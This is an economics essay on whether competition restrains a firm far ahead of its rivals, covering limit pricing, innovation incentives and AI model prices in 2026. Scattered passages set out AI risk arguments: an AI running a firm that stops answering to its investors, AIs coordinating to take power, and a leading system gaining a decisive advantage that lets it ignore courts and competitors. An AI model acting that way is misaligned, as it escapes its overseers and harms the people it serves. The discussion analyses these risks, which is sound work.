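# Market discipline when one competitor is far ahead of all its rivals

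## Market discipline and what it means to be far ahead

Market discipline is the pressure that customers, rivals and possible entrants put on a firm to charge less, serve better and behave acceptably. It works even if the firm doesn't mean well, as long as the firm loses money when it behaves badly. Bank regulators use the same phrase for the pressure that investors and other market participants put on a bank once they can see its risks. *Pillar 3 framework* (Bank for International Settlements (BIS), 2019) explains the disclosure rules for internationally active banks this way.

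Suppose a town has two bakeries that make the same loaf at the same cost, $2. If one baker raises the price to $4, customers go to the other, and the baker who raised it notices the lost sales by the end of the week. The same happens if the bread is stale or the staff are rude. Competition limits how badly either baker can treat customers, without anyone having to supervise the bakers.

Now suppose one of the bakers learns to make a loaf that people would gladly pay $3 more for, while her rival goes on selling the plain one at $2.50. Her customers can still leave, but they would have to settle for a loaf they like less. She can charge $5, or charge $4 and make them stand in a queue they would pay a dollar to avoid, and they would still do better to stay. The plain loaf is their next-best offer, the best deal they could get without the leader, and it limits how badly she can treat them before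 they leave. She has about $3 a loaf to use up through higher prices, worse conduct, or any mix of the two.

Several separate checks restrained the two bakers while they were equal. Customers could leave, and a rival could offer them a better deal. A newcomer could also rent a shop and buy an oven. Economists call a market contestable if entering and leaving it costs little, and in such a market the threat of a newcomer can restrain even a single seller. If these checks failed, the law still applied. A health inspector could examine the shops, a customer with food poisoning could go to court, and an antitrust authority could act if the two bakers agreed on a price.

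These channels depend on different conditions. Customers leave only if they notice what is wrong and have a tolerable alternative. A rival's offer depends on the rival's costs and skill, and entry depends on how hard the leader is to match. The better baker's lead directly weakens all three, but it has no obvious effect on the health inspector, who only needs to be able to tell what went wrong and penalize the baker for it.

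### Size, lead and reach

Being large, being better than rivals and being beyond their reach are different things, though they are easily confused. A chain with forty shops is large, but it has no lead if another chain sells the same bread next door. A baker with one oven and the best bread in the county has a lead but hardly any market share, since she sells out by nine in the morning. Her lead may also be easy to take away, because if her bread is better only because of a longer rise, a rival could copy it within a month. A firm can also be out of reach without being any better, for example because it owns the only flour mill for fifty miles.

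A capability lead is the distance between the best competitor and the next best in cost, quality or speed. Rivals are at rough parity when they are close enough that customers would accept one in place of another. One can measure a lead as a difference in cost (the leader bakes a loaf for fifty cents less), as a difference in value to the customer (the $3 above), or as the time the next best would need to catch up. A lead can be large by one measure and small by another. A patent on a slightly better oven might give its owner a tiny cost advantage for twenty years, while a new recipe might be worth a great deal for a fortnight. Roughly, the money measures show how much room the leader has to behave badly today, and the time measure shows how long that room will last.

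Value also depends on who is buying. If the plain loaf is good enough for most of the town, improving the better loaf further won't stop customers from leaving its baker, however far ahead she is by her own standards.

### The claim under test

The claim that competition could keep very capable AI in check comes largely from Robin Hanson, an economics professor and long-standing sceptic in the debate over AI risk. He thinks competition and liability can limit the harm from AI systems much as they limit the harm from companies. In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with law and competition pushing each supplier to make systems that behave lawfully and give customers what they want. When a system misbehaves, the harm falls mostly on its maker and users, so they have reason to test and monitor it. Where a failure could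 hurt outsiders more than the maker, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He grants that competing firms sometimes pollute, or cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, but he considers such cases rare.

Hanson's earlier blog post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) explains the mechanism more clearly. People mostly help and hurt each other through roles, such as employer and employee, supplier and customer, or one army and another. AIs that take over those roles will do their harm through them too, and competition already limits that kind of harm. A landlord can't exploit a tenant much if the tenant can move, and an army has to reckon with all the other armies that might oppose it. Hanson gives the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stops sending cars to where the passengers are, the firm notices quickly and replaces it. He also considers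 an AI that runs a whole firm and stops answering to the investors. He compares this to a management coup, a familiar problem that is bad for the investors but not much of a threat to anyone else.

Hanson sees no reason for such harms to get worse "unless AI makes such competition much less effective at limiting harms", and his scenario has many suppliers offering similar abilities at similar prices. The Quillette essay has the same premise, that the best AIs in each area "have many similarly able competitors". He assumes rough parity and expects it to last, so he isn't claiming that market discipline would restrain a firm far ahead of all its rivals.

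An AI can be far ahead of the people who deal with it, or far ahead of the next-best AI. Hanson is relaxed about the first gap. He points out that advertisers and video-game designers have outmatched individual customers for decades, and that customers are protected, if by anything, by competition among persuaders and by other teams that advise them on whom to believe. Similarly, he argues, people who face clever AIs will have AI advisers. That seems right as long as the adviser is about as good as the system it is assessing. If one system is well ahead of all the rest, its customers and their advisers are both behind it.

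Another of Hanson's arguments would hold even if one competitor were far ahead. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a gradual loss of human control to systems that chase easily measured goals and their own influence. Hanson draws on the economics of agency, which studies what happens when a principal pays an agent to act on his behalf but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can then earn an "agency rent", a gain beyond what it would take to hire him if nothing were hidden. According to Hanson, the large literature on agency has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things equal. Its models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents are still modest. In his example, a twelve-year-old monarch must hire people to run the kingdom, and it is far from obvious that the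 child would do worse by hiring smarter people.

This is a reason to think that some checks might not depend on the gap. But Hanson also lists factors that do make agency harder, including agents who are more unique, agents who can coordinate more easily, and actions that other agents can't observe. An agent far ahead of all others is unique almost by definition, and the others are badly placed to see what it is doing. The argument also assumes "other things equal", which fails when people give abler agents harder tasks, since those are harder to watch. The monarch is probably fine with a whole pool of brilliant ministers to choose from, but the example doesn't show what happens with one brilliant minister and several mediocre ones.

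Much therefore depends on how likely a large lead is. Hanson thinks a sudden runaway lead is very unlikely. He is arguing against "foom", a scenario in which one AI finds a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method allowed and overtakes everyone. Panickssery (2023), a linkpost to "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", quotes him putting the chance of this at much less than one percent. Among other things, foom needs an advance that arrives in one big lump, improves abilities across the board and stays secret within one project, and each of those is rare. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But they may well not be independent. Vasco Grilo, in a comment under the excerpts, suggests that lumpiness and breadth go together, because an ability to self-improve would itself bring fast progress.

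Hanson's figure also covers much more than a lead. In the foom scenario, the AI becomes an agent and its goals change radically without its owners noticing. A company's models could be two years ahead of everyone else's without any of this happening, and Ajeya Cotra's scenario of a dominant AI company starts from this more ordinary kind of lead. Someone can agree with Hanson about foom and still wonder how competition would affect such a company.

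The usual reply to Hanson is that competition and liability depend on conditions that advanced AI could remove. AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* gives the example of a household robot that malfunctions and stabs its owner while loading the dishwasher. The family sues the manufacturer and buys another brand next time, and manufacturers gradually learn to make safer robots. This works only if there is a court to sue in and another brand to buy. If progress comes in occasional large jumps, the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all others combined, by force or otherwise. It could then ignore both courts and competitors. AISafety.info adds that even smooth progress might not be enough, because AI systems could eventually become able to coordinate to take power. Such coordination would undermine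 competition even among equals, as price-fixing does between two equal bakers.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) disputes a later post in which Hanson called large organisations "in effect 'super-intelligences'" and credited competition between them with keeping them tolerable. It argues that AIs will be far more intelligent than any organisation, so our experience of controlling groups of people, which is difficult but manageable, tells us very little. One commenter under the post replies that a single AI becomes dominant only after it has pulled away from the others, so its superior intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to control its early growth. That is fair, and it means that the checks get a chance to work while the lead is still small, but it doesn't settle whether they would slow the lead or speed it up.

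### Companies as the precedent

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent on this question, argues that a corporation beats any single person at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner, but does little better than its best member at work they can't share. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have fielded its strongest Go player and still lost to the world champion. The most important point for market discipline is that a corporation deals with rivals of equal size, larger alliances, governments and trading partners, whose people think as fast as its own staff and at least as well. Many of the penalties also fall on executives personally. A manager who had a rival's chief executive assassinated would run the legal risk himself and collect only part of the gain.

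Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving AI could escape competitive pressure even from a small head start. Suppose the second-best project is two months behind, and the leading AI then begins to think much faster than people do. If it thought a thousand times faster (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), it would do about 167 years of human-speed thinking in those two months. A two-month lead would be close to parity in most industries, but calendar time is a poor measure of a lead when competitors work at very different speeds.

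Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos on AI alignment, asks how much better a group can do than the individuals in it. He models the quality of each person's idea as a draw from a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and assumes the group uses its best idea. He reports an average of about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand. (The curve he describes should give roughly 150 and 165, but returns diminish either way.) Even this overestimates real companies, because someone at the top has to recognise the best idea. Miles's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which a commentator took for a mistake and which more or less won the game. A company of human players would almost certainly have rejected it. Companies are also slow to react, so governments can sometimes keep up with them.

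If Yudkowsky and Miles are right, companies have mostly been kept in check by near-equals in general ability. Even very large companies hire only humans, and hiring more people adds breadth more readily than it improves strategy. That record therefore can't show whether the same checks would hold an agent far abler than every rival and regulator. A firm with ordinary human managers can still pull far ahead of its rivals in one line of business, on cost or quality. Such firms provide some evidence of what a wide gap does to customers and competitors, but they are a poor guide to what it would do to courts, since a judge who faces a brilliant manufacturer is still dealing with people.

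Each channel has to be examined separately, because its check on the leader may fade gradually as the gap widens, stop at some threshold, or not depend on the gap at all. The better baker's customers put up with a little more for each improvement in her bread, which looks like gradual fading. A check can also stop at a threshold. Once a lead is drastic, the leader's ordinary monopoly price is below the rival's cost, so the rival no longer affects the price. The health inspector may be a check that works the same however far apart the bakers are, at least until one of them understands food chemistry so much better than the inspector that the inspector can no longer tell what is in the bread.

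## How the next-best offer limits the leader's price

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and every customer buys from whichever is cheaper. Each firm can make unlimited units at a cost of 60 apiece. If one charges 70, the other can charge 69 and take the whole market. The first can respond with 68, and so on until the price reaches 60, where any further cut would mean selling at a loss. Competition between two equal firms is therefore enough to hold the price at cost.

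Now one of them finds a way to make the product for 40. At a price of P, customers buy 100 − P units, so they buy 30 at 70 and 40 at 60. Without a rival, the leader would charge 70 and earn 30 on each of 30 units, or 900. (With this demand, a monopolist's most profitable price is halfway between its unit cost and 100, the price at which nobody buys.) But if the leader charged 70, a rival with a unit cost of 60 could charge 69 and make a profit. So the leader has to charge about 60, where it earns 20 on each of 40 units, or 800. Economists call this the limit price, the highest price the leader can charge without losing its customers to the next-best rival.

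Customers still pay 60 after the discovery, so the leader keeps the entire saving. If both firms had found the cheaper method, undercutting would have lowered the price to 40.

If the leader's cost is 10 instead, the halfway point is 55. The leader charges 55 because it earns slightly more there (2,025) than at 60 (2,000). The rival can't sell below 60 without a loss, so it no longer limits the leader's price. That limit stops having an effect once the leader's cost falls to 20, because the leader would then choose a price of 60 even without the rival. In the table below, the customers' gain is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, summed over all units.

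| Leader's unit cost | Price with no rival | Price with a rival at 60 | Leader's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 800 |
| 40 | 70 | 60 | 800 | 800 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

The economist Kenneth Arrow made this distinction in 1962, in work on the incentive to invent. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) gives a modern account of the argument. In Arrow's terms, the lead in this example is drastic at a cost of 10 and non-drastic at a cost of 40.

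Customers in the table never pay more than 60, and they pay less once the lead becomes drastic, because the leader lowers its price to sell more. But the price then stops following the rival's cost. If the rival's cost falls from 60 to 56, a leader with a cost of 40 has to cut its price to 56, while a leader with a cost of 10 goes on charging 55. The leader's own cost affects the price only when the lead is drastic. A fall from 40 to 30 doesn't lower the price, but customers get half of any fall below 20.

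Whether a lead is drastic also depends on how much buyers value the product. If demand were Q = 200 − P, a leader with a cost of 10 would like to charge 105, but the rival at 60 would again prevent it. Even a leader with no costs would want to charge 100, which is still above 60. So if buyers value the product enough, a weak rival can keep limiting the leader's price for a long time.

### When the leader's product is better

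The same reasoning works when the leader's advantage is in quality. Suppose all buyers are alike and value the leader's product at v1 and the rival's at v2, and that the rival can supply its product at a unit cost of c. The rival's best offer is to sell at c, which leaves the buyer with v2 − c. At a price of p, the leader's product leaves the buyer with v1 − p. The buyer stays with the leader as long as v1 − p is at least v2 − c, so the leader can charge up to

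c + (v1 − v2).

The better baker's customers, for example, might value her loaf at $7 and the plain loaf at $4. The rival charged $2.50 for the plain loaf but would drop to her cost of $2 if she were desperate for customers. The better baker can then charge up to $5, which leaves her customers $2 of value per loaf. If she improves her bread until it is worth $12, she can charge $10, and her customers still keep $2. At the highest price she can charge, customers always keep v2 − c, the value of the plain loaf minus the rival's cost, however large v1, the value of the better loaf, becomes.

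The buyer's minimum therefore depends only on what the rival offers. If the plain loaf improves and is worth $5, the better baker has to cut the price to $4, and every customer keeps a dollar more, including those who never buy the plain loaf. If a second baker could make the $7 loaf for $2, the price would fall to $2 and customers would keep $5. A weak rival still guarantees buyers a minimum, but the leader keeps the gain from the better product unless a rival can match it.

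To keep its customers, the leader must offer them at least as much value as they would get from the next-best offer. This is somewhat reassuring about leaders who are far ahead, because that minimum doesn't shrink as the gap grows, and it limits bad conduct that customers can see as well as price. But each improvement the leader makes lets it charge more above its costs.

The argument treats v2, the value of the next-best offer, as fixed, but it isn't always. A law firm might be happy with the second-best research software until the firms it faces in court buy the best. Its software is then worth less to it, even though the software is no worse than before. Where buyers compete with each other, the leader's progress can lower v2, and the minimum falls with it.

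### Where the guarantee breaks

In the simple model, the leader takes the whole market at just under 60. The rival sells nothing but still protects customers, because it is ready to sell if the price goes up. Few firms can stay in business for long without sales. If the rival has rent to pay, it closes, and it may stop investing well before that. The leader with a cost of 40 can then raise its price from 60 to 70, which reduces the customers' gain from 800 to 450. With a drastic lead, the rival's exit doesn't affect the price, because the leader was already charging 55. In the bakery example, however, the leader could then charge up to $7, the most customers would pay if they had no other bread.

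A rival that has shut down still protects customers if it can reopen quickly and cheaply, as in a contestable market. If the developer of an open-weight AI model goes bankrupt, anyone with enough chips can still offer the model at roughly the cost of running it, because its trained parameters have been published. Customers therefore still have a fallback, though it stays at the level of the last published model.

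Limited supply can also break the guarantee. Suppose the rival can make only 2 units. The leader, with a cost of 40, can let the rival sell both, charge the remaining customers 69 and earn 841, which is more than the 800 it earns by staying at 60. If the rival could make 10 units, the leader would earn only 625 this way and would do better to stay at 60. So the rival can hold the price down without being able to serve everyone, as long as it could take enough customers to make a higher price less profitable for the leader.

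A limit on the leader's capacity has a different effect. A leader with a cost of 10 that can make only 20 units cannot serve the extra customers a price of 55 would bring, so it sells its 20 units at about 60 and leaves the rest of the market to the rival. The rival's cost sets the price again, even though the leader's cost advantage is as large as before.

When a seller can set a separate price for each customer, buyers who can't switch lose the protection they get from those who can. Suppose the better baker has a hundred customers. Ninety would switch to the plain loaf if she charged more than $5, and ten are allergic to it and would pay her up to $12. If her loaf costs $2 to make and she has to set one price, she does best at $5, where she earns $300. At $12 she would keep only the ten and earn $100. The ten therefore pay $5 because the other ninety could leave. If she can tell the two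 groups apart, she can charge the ten $12 each and still charge the others $5.

Customers can lose from individual pricing even when they have a good alternative. Suppose a rival charges 60 and the leader has a cost of 10. If the leader must set a single price, it charges 55. If it could price each customer separately, it would charge about 60 to everyone who values the product at 60 or more, and charge everyone else their full valuation. The customers' gain would fall from 1,012.5 to 800, the same as if they could buy only from the rival.

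### One leader and many small rivals

So far there has been one rival, able to serve the whole market at a constant cost. Often a large firm faces many small ones, each of which takes the market price as given and produces more when the price rises. The large firm sells to whoever is left over. Its best price then satisfies

markup share = s / (e + f(1 − s)).

The markup share is the part of the price that exceeds the cost of one more unit. The leader's market share is s. The elasticity of market demand, e, is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. The elasticity of the rivals' supply, f, is the percentage by which the rivals increase their output for the same rise. William Landes and Richard Posner popularised the formula in 1981, though *Effective Market Shares and Antitrust* (Weisman, 2011) credits Saving with pioneering it.

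The formula follows from how many sales the leader loses when it raises its price. If e = f = 1 and the leader has half the market, a one percent price increase makes customers buy one percent less in total, which is two percent of the leader's sales. The small rivals, which together are as large as the leader, also produce one percent more, and this takes another one percent of the leader's sales. The leader therefore loses three percent of its sales and earns the most profit with a markup share of 0.33. With s = 0.9, the same steps give a loss of about 1.22 percent and a markup share of 0.82. The price is 1.5 times the cost of one more unit in the first case and 5.5 times in the second.

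A large share doesn't imply a large markup. If the small rivals could expand easily, say with f = 10, a leader with 90% of the market would have a markup share of only 0.45. In the limit-price example, which is the extreme case, the leader has all the customers but still can't charge more than 60, because at any higher price the rival would supply as much as anyone wanted. Share also depends partly on the price the leader chose, and the elasticities would probably change as a firm grew, so one can't predict its new markup just by plugging in a larger share.

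### AI model prices in 2026

AI developers publish their prices, and the gap between the best model and the next best changed quickly in 2026, so the theory can be checked against their price lists. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and they charge more for output, the text the model produces, than for input, the text the customer sends. Here "$5/$25" means $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

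In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered its most capable model, Mythos Preview, to a restricted group of organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists the model at $25/$125, five times the rate for Opus, the company's next tier. *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's price list effective from 31 August, gives $5/$25 for every Opus version from 4.5 to 5. The higher price is consistent with a leader charging for the gap, but the model may also have been expensive to run. It's unclear how much anyone paid, because Anthropic chose the customers and was committing up to $100 million in usage credits, mostly to the same programme.

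On 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Fable 5, at $10/$50, and claimed the best results on nearly every benchmark it had tested. The price was 60% below that of Mythos Preview. The new wave of rival models had yet to arrive, so a rival's current offer can't easily explain the cut. Running costs may have fallen. A seller that expands from about fifty chosen organisations to the general public also reaches customers who will pay less, so even a monopolist would probably lower its price. Anthropic may also have set the price with the coming rival models in mind. Two days later, *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering cuts because it expected Anthropic to cut its own prices.

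The blog post *Frontier AI Just Got Better and Cheaper* collects figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an index. Two developers had a model scoring above 50 on the index in early June, and six did by 17 July. The last column below shows the average cost of running one of the index's tasks, which accounts for some models using many more tokens than others.

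| Model (developer) | Index score | List price | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60 | $10/$50 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 59 | $5/$30 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 57 | $3/$15 | $0.94 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 56 | $5/$25 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 54 | $2/$6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 51 | $1/$6 | $0.21 |

By the quality formula, someone who bought Fable 5 rather than Sol should have valued the difference at at least $1.71 a task, which is a lot for one point on an index. Some customers presumably had work where the difference was much larger than one point. Fable 5 came first on a test of professional knowledge work, for instance, although Sol beat it on the coding index. Other customers may have put off switching or found it costly. An index averages over tasks, but v1 − v2 varies by task and buyer, and for many of them it is zero. In Axios'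 *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026), Zack Kass, formerly of OpenAI, similarly says that at some point the next model stops mattering to a given customer.

The largest cuts were to the prices of the cheapest models. On 30 July, three weeks after launching Luna, OpenAI reduced its price by 80%, from $1/$6 to $0.20/$1.20. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Flash at almost the same time. Axios put its output price at about 28 cents per million tokens, against $25 for Opus 4.8, and described its performance on complex coding tests as close to that of Opus. Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.1 at an aggressively low price. Developers near the bottom of the market had many similar competitors, so one would expect undercutting to bring prices closest to cost there.

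Anthropic held the price of Fable 5, but on 24 July it released Opus 5, which comes close to Fable 5 at half the price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models closely, noted that Opus 5 had passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Opus 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 but has the same list price, $5/$25. For a buyer, this is as good as a price cut, because what counts is the product's value minus its price.

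Selling both models can also help a firm charge different customers different prices. Gilbert warns that Arrow's results don't carry over directly to new products, partly because a firm can sometimes earn more by selling an old product alongside a new one than by selling the new one alone. With Opus 5 at half the price, Anthropic could compete for customers who were considering Sol or Kimi K3 and still charge $10/$50 to anyone who insisted on Fable 5. This may be why the top price didn't change while the lead shrank. A drastic lead would also let a firm set its price without regard to rivals, but a one-point lead is hardly drastic when close substitutes sell for half the price.

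Journalists mostly attribute the changes to competition. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes the release as a response to pricing pressure from Sol and Chinese competitors. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes both companies as fighting to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models. Neither outlet has access to the companies' reasons, and other explanations are possible.

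Falling costs are the obvious alternative explanation for a price cut. Anthropic says that Opus 5 came within half a percent of Fable 5's best score on one coding benchmark at half the cost per task, and one of its early customers reported that it used a seventh of the reasoning tokens that Opus 4.8 needed. If the model is cheaper to run, Anthropic could charge less even without a rival. But a leader with a non-drastic lead has no reason to pass on a saving that its rivals don't share. When they do share it, competition pushes the price down. A developer's running costs are unlikely to fall by 80% in the three weeks after a launch, so the timing makes the Luna cut look somewhat more like a response to the market than a saving passed on.

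Customers had also become more careful. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* mentions months of complaints about the cost of tokens before Kimi K3 appeared, and Ars Technica reports that companies were curbing their use of AI. More price-sensitive customers would push down even a monopolist's price. OpenAI had its own reason to seek more usage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that with enough usage the company wouldn't need especially high margins to pay for training. Both companies were also expected to sell shares to the public, and may have been willing to accept lower prices to increase usage.

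Some rivals raised their prices instead. Lv (2026), in *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*, reports that DeepSeek announced a "significant" price rise on 6 August, about a week after V4 Flash came out. Demand from AI agents had soared, and DeepSeek's service was becoming unreliable at busy hours. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, had raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter while its call volume grew by 400%. These low-priced rivals were short of capacity. A rival without enough chips can't take many more customers, however low its list price. In the formula for many small rivals, this means a low f, which gives the leader more room to raise its price.

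Lv also argues that OpenAI's cut failed to stop developers from leaving. Lv's evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, whose customers sent 11.31 trillion tokens through V4 Flash and 3.54 trillion through Luna in the week of 3 August. These figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, and one week's totals can't show whether Luna gained or lost customers after the cut. V4 Flash was still much cheaper, so one would expect it to have the larger volume in either case.

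Anthropic was short of capacity too. It had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans on 23 June and restore it once it had enough computing power. In mid-July it decided to keep the model in the $100 and $200 monthly plans. Willison welcomed the change because subscribers had little reason to pay that much for a plan without the best model. Those subscribers got a better deal with no change in the price per token. The next version, Fable 5.1, also kept the $10/$50 rate, but Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), reported a 75% cut in the charge for text the model has already processed. The cut matters most for agents, which repeatedly reread the same material.

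Fable's headline price finally fell with version 5.2, which cost $8/$40 by November 2026. According to the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had beaten Fable 5.1 on both coding tests, and Fable 5.2 beat Astra on both. Anthropic therefore charged less for the model that was ahead on coding than for the one that had been behind. This can happen because the most a leader can charge is the rival's cost plus the value of the gap between them, and that limit falls if the rival's cost drops by more than the gap's value rises. Lower running costs at Anthropic could also explain the price cut, and the price list isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

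## How the size of the gap changes the effort to improve

A weak rival can hold down the leader's price, but customers gain much more over the years if some firm keeps improving the product. Whether any firm does depends on what an improvement would earn. Gilbert defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can make by investing in research minus the profit it would make without investing. A firm that already earns a lot may therefore have less reason to innovate than one that earns nothing.

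In a hypothetical industry with two firms, if one is ahead, it earns 10 and the other earns 0. If they are level, each earns 4 when competition is soft, for example because they avoid undercutting each other, and 1 when it is fierce.

| Advance | Gain under soft competition | Gain under fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| A level firm gets ahead | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| A laggard draws level | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

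When competition is fierce, firms that are level with their rivals earn little, so they try harder to get ahead. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. But a laggard that catches up would also earn little, so fierce competition gives it less reason to try. This is called the Schumpeterian effect, after Joseph Schumpeter, who doubted that perfect competition was the best setting for research.

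Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built a model around these two effects in *Competition and Innovation*. Firms advance step by step, so a laggard has to draw level before it can get ahead. A firm that is one step ahead charges the limit price, which here equals the laggard's cost, and keeps the difference between that price and its own cost. If each step cuts costs by a fifth, the leader's profit is a fifth of the industry's revenue. Research costs rise with the square of a firm's rate of advance. Copying also moves a laggard forward at a rate h without any research.

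Let π be the leader's profit and Δ the share of it that a level firm misses out on (0.6 under soft competition in the example and 0.9 under fierce). If firms care about future profits as much as present ones, a level firm's research gives it a rate of advance of

n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

and a laggard's research gives it a rate of

m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n.

With π = 0.2 and h = 0.1, moving from soft to fierce competition raises a level firm's rate from 0.40 to 0.51 advances a year and lowers the laggard's from 0.25 to 0.21. The laggard's rate falls proportionally much less than its immediate reward, which drops from 4 to 1, because a laggard that draws level also gets a chance to take the lead, and taking the lead from a level position is now worth more.

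Under fierce competition, level firms also break away sooner and laggards take longer to catch up, so with these numbers one firm is ahead 77% of the time instead of 69%. The industry's total rate of advance, including catching up, falls slightly, from 0.49 to 0.47 a year. If competition is very soft, firms spend more of their time level and have little reason to advance, so more competition can speed up progress. For some values of π and h, progress follows an inverted U, first rising and then falling as competition gets fiercer.

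The leader in this model does no research because the model assumes that the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances again. The gap therefore never exceeds one step. This assumption keeps the algebra manageable but leaves out the case of a firm five steps ahead.

### British firms and Swiss students

To test the model, Aghion and colleagues looked at 311 firms listed in London, in seventeen industries, between 1973 and 1994. They counted each firm's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by subtracting an industry's average profit margin from one, so a score of 1 would mean prices equal costs. Patenting was highest at a score of about 0.95, near the median, and lower on either side.

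Innovation can change how competitive an industry is, so Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the Thatcher privatisations and the European single market. The curve kept its shape. It also had the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant.

"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" measured the technological gap in an industry by how far its firms were, on average, behind the most productive one. Where firms were closer together, they patented more at every level of competition, and the inverted U relating patenting to competition was steeper. The more competitive industries also had wider gaps. This fits the prediction that level firms try harder to break away when competition is stronger, although competition also drives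 out the least productive firms, which should narrow the gap.

This is only indirect evidence about a firm far ahead of all its rivals, because the average distance can be the same whether one firm leads a closely matched group or the firms are spread out evenly. Profit margins are also an imprecise measure of competition. A leader with a large cost advantage has a high margin even if it would lose every customer by raising its price by a penny.

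*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment with students in Zurich in which the researchers set both the level of competition and the gap between rivals. The students played in pairs, and in each round one of the two could buy a chance of moving up a step. A 20% chance cost 24 points and a 40% chance cost 96. A player who was ahead earned 200 points a round, and a player who was behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 each with no competition and nothing under full competition. Players who were behind got an extra 30 percentage points of chance for free, to represent copying.

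In an experiment with 86 students, the game had either a 10% or an 80% chance of ending after each round, so players could expect either a long or a short game. The table shows how full competition changed their investment in the first round, when chance alone had decided who was level and who was behind.

| Position | Long future | Short future |
|---|---|---|
| Level | +35% | +28% |
| Behind | −20% | −42% |

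Laggards with a long future reduced their effort less, as we would expect if they also considered what they could win after catching up.

Another 118 students played for fifty rounds from a level start. The better player in each pair finished at step 11.7 on average with no competition and at step 13.5 with full competition. Overall progress therefore rose with competition, and the falling side of the inverted U did not appear. Players in this version could get several steps ahead, but in about 80% of the observations they were at most one step apart. The experiments are good evidence that competition encourages players who are level and discourages those who are behind, but they include few wide leads.

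### When the follower gives up

A laggard in these experiments could always hope to catch up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny gap can end a race when the laggard has no such hope.

In a hypothetical patent race, two firms do research at the same pace, so the one that started a day earlier is always a day ahead. A firm's chance of making the discovery on a given day depends only on how many days of research it has done. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm, but two firms that both kept going until the discovery would lose money on average.

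The follower drops out at once, even though it could still win by luck and its chance may be almost as good as the leader's. If both firms carried on, each would eventually have enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even against a rival that never quits. The leader would reach that point a day earlier and would then be certain to stay, so the follower, still expecting a loss, would leave. Both firms can work this out at the start, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

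This striking result depends on a lot of assumptions. The two firms can't both expect a profit, since then neither would have to leave. They must be able to see each other's progress, and the follower must not be able to work faster and overtake. Firms must also be unable to commit to staying in no matter what happens, because a follower that could might scare off the leader.

Firms keep racing if the follower has a real chance of taking the lead, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. For example, firms may need to find a basic concept before they can develop a product. A follower that happens to find the concept first takes the lead, and the former leader may then quit. Both may therefore keep trying until one finds it. Secrecy can have the same effect, because if the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay, the follower can overtake before the leader responds.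 As the delay approaches zero, the follower again quits at the start. So transparency, which usually helps customers, can discourage the rival they depend on for competition.

Once the follower has gone, the leader can take its time. Kassab and Xie (2025) put numbers on this in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. A firm needs 16 points of knowledge to win a prize of 20. In each round it can do nothing, buy one point for 0.2 or buy two points for 0.8, and if both firms do some research, each picks up an extra point from the other. Two firms that start level both go at full speed, gain three points a round and finish in six rounds. If one starts two points ahead, the follower quits at once, and the leader slows to one point a round and takes fourteen. (With a gap of a single point, both firms randomise and the follower sometimes catches up.)

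Together, the firms end up with more in the uneven race, 17.2 instead of 10.4, because they spend much less on research. The people waiting for the invention, who aren't counted in this total, wait more than twice as long.

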